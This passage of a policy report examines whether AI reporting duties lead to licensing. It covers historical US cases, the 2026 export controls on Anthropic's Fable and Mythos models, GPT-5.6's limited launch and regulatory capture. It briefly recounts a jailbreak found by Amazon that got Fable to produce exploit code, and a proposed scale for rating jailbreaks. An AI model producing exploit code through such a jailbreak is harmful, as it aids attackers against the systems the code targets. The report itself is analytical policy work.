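| US dietary ingredients | 1994: notice before sale | No approval requirement | Does not apply | Lets the FDA object |
| US nuclear power | None for private reactors | 1954: license | The end of a government monopoly | Officials had their own experience |
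| US aviation | No federal reporting duty | 1926: licenses and certificates | Safety fears and industry support | None |

### Why these cases cannot give the odds

Licensing followed reporting in five of the table's seven rows, but that share is not a reliable estimate of how often reporting leads to licensing. Writers remember the drug and chemical laws because those laws ended in strict control. They rarely write histories of reporting duties that remained routine for decades or that governments quietly repealed.

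Licensing laws that followed reporting duties can't show on their own whether reporting made licensing more likely. That requires comparing how often governments licensed activities with and without reporting duties. Suppose that governments imposed reporting duties on 100 hazardous activities and later required licenses for ten of them. If they also later required licenses for ten of another 100 activities without reporting duties, the chance was 10% in both groups and reporting made no difference. If they licensed only two in the second group, reporting might have raised the chance from 2% to 10%. Someone who studied only the ten licensing laws that followed reporting would find the same ten apparent examples of reporting leading to licensing in both scenarios.

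The political scientist Barbara Geddes demonstrated the problem in 1990. Scholars studying a few fast-growing economies, such as South Korea and Taiwan, had noticed that their governments repressed labor unions, and some inferred that repression helped growth. When Geddes examined a much larger group of developing countries, including slow-growing ones, the relationship largely disappeared.

Even a complete count would be hard to interpret. Governments tend to require reports about things that already worry them, and that worry could lead to licensing even without the reports. The result also depends on when the counting stops. In 2015, US chemicals would have looked like a field where almost 40 years of required notices had not led to licensing. California's AI reporting law has been in force for less than a year.

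Anyone who classifies the cases after learning how they ended can also make the pattern look stronger or weaker. The 1938 drug law let officials refuse an application, so a critic could call it a license from the start and move drugs into the group that had no earlier reporting. The 1996 pathogen rules similarly required permission for transfers.

A fairer study would track every federal reporting duty adopted in a particular decade, including those that Congress or a president later repealed, as Trump did with the 2023 AI order. It would compare the hazards those duties covered with similar hazards that companies had no duty to report. Researchers would have to define what counts as a license before looking at the results.

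Individual histories can still disprove absolute claims. The history of dietary supplements shows that a notice requirement doesn't always become an approval requirement, even at an agency that requires approval for drugs. Individual histories can also show how a particular change happened, if someone recorded the reasons. Kefauver's letter is strong evidence that the FDA's files influenced the 1962 law, because he wrote it while Congress was still considering the bill and named what he had found in the files.

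## How early access became control over releases in the United States in 2026

American AI policy moved from voluntary testing to control over releases in about two months. In April 2026 federal officials could test some new models by agreement with their developers, but they had never taken one off the market. By late June they had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI was holding back a third at their request. Much of the record of these decisions is still secret, unlike the files on thalidomide, so the causes are harder to establish.

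### From Mythos to Executive Order 14409

The government already had early access to some models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST, the standards agency, access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements didn't cover every frontier developer or provide for publishing the results.

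In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company considered the model too disruptive for any existing safeguards and let only a handful of organizations use it. Over about the next ten weeks, Anthropic worked with several agencies on the government's response.

Officials considered a stricter policy than the one they adopted. In May, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying a security review before release and compared it to drug approval (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Officials had planned to give the government 90 days with each model but cut this to 30, a change that press reports called critical for winning over skeptical companies, according to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in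 the Chokepoint State*.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified test of its hacking ability.
2. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
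3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30-day period comes before the release to partners, though news reports often described it as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model to themselves. A developer that gave the government a model on September 1 could give it to partners on October 1, but the order wouldn't set a date for public release.

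The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That clause offered companies little protection, because it did not limit the government's powers under other laws and the order's final section gives no one a right to enforce its terms in court.

### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

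On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defense. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had tried to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

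Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Rasser writes. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before letting any foreign person, including its own employees, use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. The nonprofit Protect Democracy says in a court filing, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

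The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company immediately and without public comment. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. This was the first time they had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from everywhere. Someone who sends Fable a prompt receives an answer, not the model's weights or source code, so it is a stretch to call this exporting the model. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover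 it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, a week before the department lifted the controls.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused when officials first asked it to fix Fable or withdraw it. Anthropic said the method had exposed only minor flaws. Its report *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Fable produced code for exploiting one flaw, and that every other model tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, withdrawing Fable kept very little from attackers. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but the government has not published evidence against it.

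Commerce let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted all the controls on June 30. Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter lifting the controls set conditions. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for future models. The department could restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. The government therefore imposed control first and lifted it in exchange for a promise to report, whereas most of the debate about reporting assumes that information comes before control.

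### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day Anthropic got some of its Mythos customers back, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had already shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities. At the government's request, it first released the models to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given "the green light" for a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

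The OpenAI case fits the definition of de facto licensing better than the Anthropic case does, because OpenAI waited 12 days for officials to agree even though it had no public order to obey. Anthropic faced an actual license requirement, though Congress had designed it for exports.

### The framework nobody can read

The June order gave agencies 60 days to turn the voluntary process into a detailed framework. They finished on time, but the White House decided not to publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) described its contents using accounts from people briefed at White House meetings. The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. Models with downloadable weights are exempt. Several officials share responsibility for the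 review, rather than one agency holding it, and companies must keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it.

Officials also encouraged companies to hand over models as close as possible to public release. This makes the tests more relevant to what customers will use, but it also means a company could run a powerful model internally for months before the government saw it.

Protect Democracy sued for the framework on September 1. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which together run to 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the government's list:

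- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated July 31;
- a draft of the executive order dated May 24, which the government identified as its record on the legal authority for the framework;
- 28 messages to AI companies, dated June 25 to September 17, naming the trusted partners cleared to use a model before its release.

The messages are the best public evidence of how the process works. They began more than a month before the framework was finished, so officials were clearing partners before they had final rules. The government says the names came from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. Officials therefore used information that companies had given them about customers to tell the companies which customers could have the model early.

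The framework was still secret in early November, and Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on whether the government could withhold it. By early December, Congress had not passed a law governing the process.

### Whether the government was licensing models

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration had taken over the main functions of a licensing authority, because it decided what standards a model had to meet, who could use it first and when the public could get it. The center concedes that no single step amounted to licensing, but thinks that the steps together did, because every other developer could see from the export controls on Anthropic what could happen if it refused a request.

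Analysts who oppose licensing reached the same conclusion. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*. Londoño considers drug-style approval a bad way to govern AI, but argues that it would at least require officials to decide on technical grounds and let companies contest their decisions.

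The White House replies that companies take part voluntarily and that it does not approve releases. The June order supports this, since it disclaims any licensing requirement. Sacks likewise presented the export controls as a reluctant last resort against one company. The government also had no general rule keeping models off the market. Developers of open models were exempt, and Axios's sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to remain outside the framework.

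The reply is convincing for those developers but less so for the leading ones. Two weeks after officials disabled a competitor's models, they asked OpenAI to delay a launch, and OpenAI waited for their agreement. OpenAI didn't necessarily do so out of fear. One of its executives had told Politico that the company wanted mandatory evaluations, so it may have complied partly because it favored some kind of review. The clearest test of whether the system is voluntary would be for a leading developer to refuse review and release a powerful closed model anyway. If officials did nothing, the White House would have a much stronger case.

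### What caused the control

Officials apparently did not base the export controls on anything they found while testing Fable, which suggests that early access did not cause the controls. The government had tested Fable before its launch, and the think tank CEPA describes the model as "reviewed and cleared". The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers of computing power. Early access under the NIST agreements had also gone on for almost two years without leading to a similar restriction.

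Early access probably mattered more for GPT-5.6. Officials learned what the models could do from OpenAI's preview, early enough to ask for a limited launch. Without the preview, they might still have wanted one, but they would have had to ask OpenAI to withdraw a product that people were already using.

Anthropic's publicity is a better explanation for the change in White House policy. The administration had revoked the 2023 reporting order and opposed most AI regulation, but it began planning a review after the Mythos announcement. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed Dario Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" for the export controls, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. But the publicity doesn't explain why officials restricted these two models and reportedly planned no similar controls on others with comparable hacking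 capabilities. The administration was already in court with Anthropic over the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which may have affected the decision.

Officials also needed a legal power, which the June order did not give them. If Sacks's account is correct, they had already asked Anthropic to act and it had refused. Export law let them turn that request into a command within a day. The law dated from 2018 and had never been used this way, so it can't explain the decision alone. But of the three causes, it is the only one that was clearly necessary for the June 12 action, unless officials could have used another statute. The information that companies gave the government had more influence later, when officials chose partners and decided when GPT-5.6 could launch.

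### What each side can claim

Opponents of reporting can fairly say that the promise not to require licenses was worth little, because Trump's administration required one under a different law ten days after he signed that promise. They can also point out that officials used customer lists, which companies had supplied in confidence, to decide who got access.

The episode is not a fair example of a reporting duty growing into a license. Trump had revoked the federal reporting duty. The state laws required reports, but nobody has linked one to the June decisions. Even with no information from Anthropic, the government could have received Jassy's warning and sent the same letter.

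Supporters of reporting can argue that officials who couldn't judge a technical claim chose the broadest restriction available. A government that trusted its own test results might have told Anthropic to block Amazon's method and left Fable running. But the government already had test results for Fable, so more information would have helped only if the decision-makers had consulted and believed it.

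Advocates of a licensing law gained the strongest argument, because companies that avoided a statute were still controlled and had fewer protections than most licensing laws would give them. But a company that watched officials use export law this way might reasonably worry about how they would use a larger power. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses that worry by providing for hearings and having orders expire.

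### What a statutory license would have added

Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, proposes the kind of agency that the 2026 process lacked. It would review frontier models for 30 days before release and could also respond to emergencies.

| Protection | What companies had in 2026 | What Rasser proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Published standards | No public test for a dangerous jailbreak, a covered model or a trusted partner | Responses that match the risk, from a software patch to an emergency order |
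| Written record | A letter with no technical details, and evidence given verbally | Written findings, including an unclassified version |
| Deadlines | None for ending the export controls or the partners-only stage | 72 hours for an emergency review, then a written decision within 30 days |
| Appeal | Private talks with officials | Review by a court |

A statute would not necessarily have restored Fable sooner. If Rasser's agency had received Amazon's report on June 11, its emergency review would have ended on June 14. If it had then issued a temporary order, the full written decision might not have come until mid-July, whereas the actual controls lasted 18 days. But the agency would have had to check the report before restricting the model, and Rasser suggests only a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak. The restriction would also have lapsed if officials missed a deadline.

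The protections would matter to other companies too. Anthropic warned that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, companies would have to stop releasing new ones, since no safeguard then in use was immune to such jailbreaks. OpenAI had no way to know whether officials would apply that standard to GPT-5.6. OpenAI could have learned from a written decision on Fable which flaws officials considered serious enough to justify a recall.

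### Whether officials had the expertise to judge

*The Mythos Recall* argues that when the administration revoked the 2023 reporting order, 17 months before the Fable episode, it discarded the tools it later needed. If reporting had continued, officials would have had more practice comparing one model's weaknesses with another's.

The staffing of CAISI, the government's testing center, supports the argument. According to Rasser, CAISI had about 30 employees, had received roughly $30 million since 2024, and spent about a tenth as much as its British counterpart. Still, it had completed more than 40 evaluations and had early-access agreements with five developers. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government employed people who could assess Fable, and the failure was that the June 12 decision did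 not reflect their judgment. Rasser says it is still unclear whether anyone independent checked Amazon's findings.

The old reporting system would not have caught this jailbreak, because companies would have reported quarterly on tests they had already done. Amazon's warning reached the government within three days of Fable's release. Officials needed a quick way to decide how serious the jailbreak was, but neither the government nor the industry had an agreed scale.

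Anthropic has since proposed rating jailbreaks on four measures: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's method might have scored high on the last measure because, by Anthropic's account, it amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. It would have scored very low on the first if weaker models could do the same work. CAISI could have checked that in a few days by giving the same task to models already on sale.

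## Whether companies can capture the process

If the government adopted Anthropic's scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic would have helped decide how serious the flaws are in its own models, including Fable. The scale may be a good one, but adopting it would risk regulatory capture, in which companies steer a regulator toward their own interests. Capture could begin with reporting, because the first reports may determine which tests, thresholds and experts a later licensing agency relies on.

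### Keeping rivals out and controlling what officials see

In the classic account of capture, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that companies often want regulation because a government can do things for them that they can't, such as keep competitors out. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a new major airline to start since 1938. A few companies each gain a lot from such a rule, so they lobby hard for it, while millions of customers each lose a little and mostly don't notice. Stigler concluded that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

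An AI license could work this way even if it treated every company alike. Suppose the tests, lawyers and staff needed to get one cost $10 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $5 billion and 20% for one that earns $50 million, so the larger company might welcome the expense as a burden on smaller competitors.

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a different problem in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). An agency writing a rule has to consider the comments it receives, and a court can overturn the rule if officials ignored an important one. Nothing stops a company from sending thousands of technical pages. Officials spend their time on those pages, and groups with less money stop following the argument. Wagner called this information capture, and it can happen without bribes or false statements.

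Later writers use "capture" more broadly to include influence over which problems officials study and which facts they see. This broader meaning fits AI reporting best, since developers write the reports about their own models.

### From a company's test to a legal standard

A developer can shape the evidence by choosing how to test. Suppose a model has an independent 2% chance of breaking into a practice network on each attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once is about 18% in ten attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and about 87% in 100. A developer could honestly report any of these figures, but an official who saw only the 2% would think the model much safer than one who saw the 87%.

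A developer could also send officials more material than they can read. If it attached the logs of 1,000 test runs at 50 pages each, a reviewer who read 20 pages a day for 220 days a year would need more than 11 years to finish. Officials don't have to answer every page of a report as they would a public comment. But if they later used the reports to justify a rule, the company could challenge it in court by pointing to pages they had overlooked. Officials could have an AI model sort the logs, though the best models for the job come from the companies that file the reports.

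Companies can also influence the process through the experts the government hires. The Institute for Security and Technology examined the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026 and noted that a credible government evaluator would have to hire from frontier developers, because hardly anyone else has the skills. These hires may bring their former employer's assumptions about which risks are serious, even if they no longer own its stock.

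Companies can also propose the threshold that determines who a law covers. The July text of the FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it, so companies that lobbied them to change it could only narrow the law's coverage.

Finally, companies' existing practice can become the legal standard. Suppose the five largest developers each test a new model for about two weeks. An agency that needs a workable minimum may adopt two weeks because it knows companies can manage that. None of the five would have to change anything, and nobody would learn whether six weeks of testing would have caught more problems. Under OpenAI's framework, the government's testing center would develop its methods with developers and rely partly on measurements they supplied. The Institute warns that if companies write the benchmarks, even a neutral law ends up serving the industry. It accepts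 that some industry input is unavoidable, but wants the government to publish its methods, have independent experts check them and keep the final say over their content.

### What researchers have found about AI companies' influence

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, a bad law that companies had nothing to do with isn't capture, and neither is a good law that they helped to write.

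Researchers conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. In 15 of them, interviewees said companies influenced the agenda, meaning which problems policymakers consider. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in ten and control of information in nine. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. When they worried about capture, they mostly feared weak rules or none, rather than the strict rules against newcomers that Stigler described. One interviewee mentioned attempts to raise the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act so that it would cover fewer models.

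The study can show how influence might work, but not how much influence companies have. The interviewees were a small, hand-picked group, and none worked for a company developing general-purpose models. They also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, which makes it hard to agree on which outcomes are against the public interest. Wei and colleagues add that some accusations of capture come from companies that would benefit if people believed them.

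Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of Wagner's theory in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, removed form letters and very short comments, and used language models to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. In comments of equal length, civil society groups and universities cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles roughly eight times as often as businesses did. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators.

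That result is weaker evidence against information capture than it seems. The analysis controls for length, but length is one of the main ways to overload an agency. It also counts citations, so it might miss a company's own unpublished test data. Tran and colleagues could not measure whether the comments changed any decision. Confidential reporting would also keep universities from seeing and answering what a company submits, which they can do in a public docket.

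Companies may also exert much of their influence before the public comment period. Wagner and two colleagues later studied about 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution. They found that before the Environmental Protection Agency published its proposals, industry contacted the agency more than a hundred times as often as public interest groups did.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for similar behavior in news coverage of major AI events and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares the techniques to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles can show what companies attempted, but seldom whether those attempts changed a law.

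Spending figures have the same limit. Wei and colleagues cite a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen in which the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them. OpenAI's disclosed federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Campaign spending is now far larger. Leading the Future, a political group that favors lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

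AI companies don't lobby as one bloc, and their disagreements may give officials better information than either side would alone. But these disagreements don't protect against capture on issues where the companies' interests align. For example, OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's draft bill both proposed that federal law override state rules on frontier AI, which would leave companies with one main regulator to influence instead of several.

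### Hospitals that needed permission to expand

Certificate-of-need laws are a well-studied example of licensing that helped existing companies. In about three dozen states, a hospital that wants to open, add beds or buy certain equipment must first persuade officials that the community needs the project. Existing hospitals can usually object. The laws were supposed to hold down costs by preventing wasteful duplication. Congress began pushing states to adopt them in 1974 and stopped in the 1980s. Some states then repealed theirs, which let researchers compare states with and without the laws.

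A 1998 study by Christopher Conover and Frank Sloan found that states with long-established certificate-of-need programs had about 2% fewer hospital beds, higher costs per day and per admission, and higher hospital profits. Acute care spending per person was 5% lower, but total health spending was not significantly lower. When states repealed their laws, neither costs nor construction surged. The programs had benefited existing hospitals while delivering little of the promised saving to the public.

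The harm to patients was not always large. Pennsylvania ended its requirement in 1996, and more hospitals began to offer heart surgery. David Cutler, Robert Huckman and Jonathan Kolstad found in 2010 that patients then moved toward better surgeons, but that the cost of the extra programs roughly canceled the benefit. States that keep these laws may also differ from other states in ways the studies don't measure.

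The comparison with AI is closest where a rival can take part in the decision. A hospital can oppose a rival by telling officials that the town already has enough beds. If AI licenses were based on safety, a developer would have no reason to argue that the country has enough models, but it could still claim that a competitor's tests were inadequate. Congress could reduce this problem by telling the agency to accept technical evidence from rivals and ignore arguments about whether the market needs another model.

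### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and safety practices. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator paid a flat fee would still hope to be hired again the next year. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

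Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, then the main AI safety bill before Congress.

| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessors | The government licenses verifiers and can revoke a license | Evaluators register and certify themselves |
| Stopping a model | The Secretary of Commerce issues an order; a court can review the final one | The department must first persuade a federal court |
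| Harm that must be imminent | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| State laws | Overrides rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports | Overrides similar rules and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

The level of harm is almost the same in both, so the case that Anthropic's draft was weaker depends on the evaluators and the court. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department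 or the evaluators. It would have to weigh how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim also says the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on security, escaped models and automated AI research.

Requiring the government to prove its case to a judge serves a respectable purpose, because it makes it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike. In June, Anthropic had lost two products because of a letter from the Commerce Department. The requirement also resembles the safeguards that the Supreme Court demanded for film censorship in *Freedman*. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, compared it to officials' ability to seek urgent court orders over dangerous workplaces. He said the standard should prevent abuse without being so high that officials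 could never use the power.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court later. He also points out that an evaluator picked by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. This is the draft's worst weakness, because the department would have to prove its case to a skeptical judge with evidence from someone the developer had picked and paid.

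Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He said the thresholds for harm came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He described the draft as a translation of Anthropic's published policy framework for a few congressional offices that had wanted to see it in legislative form.

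In December Amodei took responsibility for the mistakes but said he had never read the draft, because it wasn't a serious attempt to pass a law. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), reports that he would otherwise have read every word twice and spent weeks talking to members of Congress. His account makes it less likely that there was a careful plan to weaken regulation, but it also shows how easily a company can supply the first draft of a law. Congressional offices had asked for the text. This is consistent with what *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes, that policymakers who know they lack expertise "seek expertise from those who have it".

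### The opposite accusation

Other critics accuse Anthropic of wanting too much regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that hurt startups. In December 2026, when Amodei described his work on state and federal laws, some readers made the same charge, saying he wanted strict rules to suppress open models that compete with Anthropic's, according to 凤凰网.

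The two accusations imply different motives. A company that wants to escape control would favor weak evaluators and a government that struggles to block models, while one that wants to shut out rivals would favor demanding tests that only rich developers can pass. Anthropic's draft fits the first motive better, but its support for state laws stricter than California's doesn't fit that motive well, since those laws would bind Anthropic too.

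One law could serve both motives if it made everyone pay for an evaluation that large companies could easily pass. Required testing could also unintentionally hurt developers of open models. If a model had to have safeguards that users couldn't remove, a company that kept its weights private might pass, while one that published them would probably fail. That would reduce competition, but it could also be the right decision if the model were dangerous enough.

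A company's motives are hard to prove, and the same action can look self-interested or well-intentioned. In 2024 Anthropic asked for changes to California's SB 1047 that would remove a proposed state agency and limit penalties before any harm occurred. A critic can say these changes weakened the bill. Amodei says he believed the governor would almost certainly veto it unless at least one large AI company was neutral. The governor vetoed it anyway. It is more useful to ask whom each provision would burden, and whether a less burdensome rule would give the same protection, than to argue about motives.

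Under Wei and colleagues' definition, Anthropic's draft is an attempt at influence but not yet capture, because it hasn't become law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described the reception of Amodei's proposals outside the company as chilly. Publication also worked as a safeguard, since Anthropic promised to revise the text within days of the leak. If the draft had stayed confidential, its wording might have entered a bill with much less scrutiny.

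### Safeguards

Exempting small companies addresses Stigler's problem most directly. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer with $40 million in revenue would not need an auditor or a verifier. But the Institute for Security and Technology notes that requirements such as audits can still impose an entry cost on startups when they reach the frontier. The exemption also removes oversight from small companies with dangerous models, so a legislature has to accept some risk to preserve competition.

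The bill's public register would help people detect conflicts of interest. If an investor owned 10% of a private developer, a reporter could check whether the same investor owned part of the developer's verifier, provided the verifier also disclosed its owners. The register would not show whether the verifier had chosen good tests.

The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, to report every year on whether the verifiers who check AI developers remain independent of them. This outside check is valuable because the Commerce Department, which licenses the verifiers, might be slow to admit that it had approved bad ones. But the reports would only warn Congress and would not change who pays the verifiers. Only about five companies would need a verifier, so each verifier would have few clients. One with two equal clients would lose half its income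 if it angered either of them.

Better evidence supports changing who chooses and pays auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

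An AI law could copy all three changes. Repeating the measurements would be harder than it is for chimney smoke, because evaluators don't yet agree on how to measure a model's danger. Random assignment also works less well when only two or three firms are qualified. The Institute suggests that government staff could assess the models instead, since there are few frontier developers. That would remove the payment problem but leave the government dependent on one small agency.

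Limits on moving between government and industry address the risk that officials will favor companies that might hire them. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Federal law already bars officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own financial interests, and bars former officials from representing a company in a specific matter they handled. These rules don't stop a former official from advising the company privately. A five-year ban on returning to industry would help with that, but it might deter researchers from joining the agency. Congress could raise pay to attract them, or apply the longest bans only to people who approve or refuse models.

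Information from outside the companies is the best protection against information capture, because a developer can't choose how to present evidence it doesn't control. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI did. Cloud providers could report large training runs, and government testers could repeat a developer's experiments. Outsiders have interests too, as Amazon did when it warned officials about Fable, so officials would still need to check outsiders' claims. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public submit a confidential incident report, but it wouldn't protect employees who did so from being fired.

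Developers also control what they leave out of their public reports. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework may never examine whether it deleted too much. The Institute suggests that developers file a complete confidential copy with the regulator and that someone have the power to settle disputes over the deletions.

### Whether reporting is easier to capture than licensing

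Companies have less to gain from the kind of capture Stigler described under reporting rules than under licensing. Complying with the federal reporting rule proposed in 2024 would have taken too little staff time to keep out anyone who could afford a frontier training run. A licensing requirement can delay a competitor's product for months, so companies have a much stronger reason to influence whoever grants the licenses.

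Reporting rules are more vulnerable to information capture than licensing is. A company that only has to report can choose a weak test and carry on whether or not officials are satisfied. A licensing agency that recognizes the test is weak can refuse to approve the model until the company runs a better one. Licensing decisions are also more visible, because a company that is refused can complain or sue, and outsiders can see which models the agency approved. If reports are confidential, an official could accept misleading ones for years without anyone noticing.

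Starting with reports postpones the risk that incumbents will use a license against rivals, but not the risk of information capture. If officials learn how to recognize a dangerous model mainly from five companies' reports, they may later write those companies' tests into the license. Congress could lower that risk by requiring the agency to publish the proposed tests, invite outside researchers to try to defeat them, and justify each one again before making it a condition of approval.

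## Whether the government could misuse or leak what it learns

A government that collects confidential reports has to keep them secure and decide which officials may use them, and for what. Kolt and colleagues list interception by outsiders and misuse by the intended recipients among the obstacles to AI reporting. Either would harm more than one company, because developers who expect their reports to leak or be used as evidence against them will put less in them, and a later licensing agency will have less to learn from.

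### The 2024 breach of chemical plant records

For about 16 years the Department of Homeland Security ran a program to keep terrorists away from dangerous chemicals. Facilities with more than a set amount of a listed chemical had to report how much they held and how they stored it. High-risk facilities also filed an assessment of their weak points and a security plan covering fences, locks and alarms. They submitted the names of people seeking access to restricted areas so that officials could check those people for terrorist ties. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) kept all of this in one online system.

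In January 2024 an intruder got in through a flaw in Ivanti Connect Secure, a product for remote access. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* says the intruder installed a tool on the Ivanti device for running commands and used it several times over two days. On January 19, four days before the intrusion began, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in the same product. CISA later told Congress that it had quickly followed the order itself.

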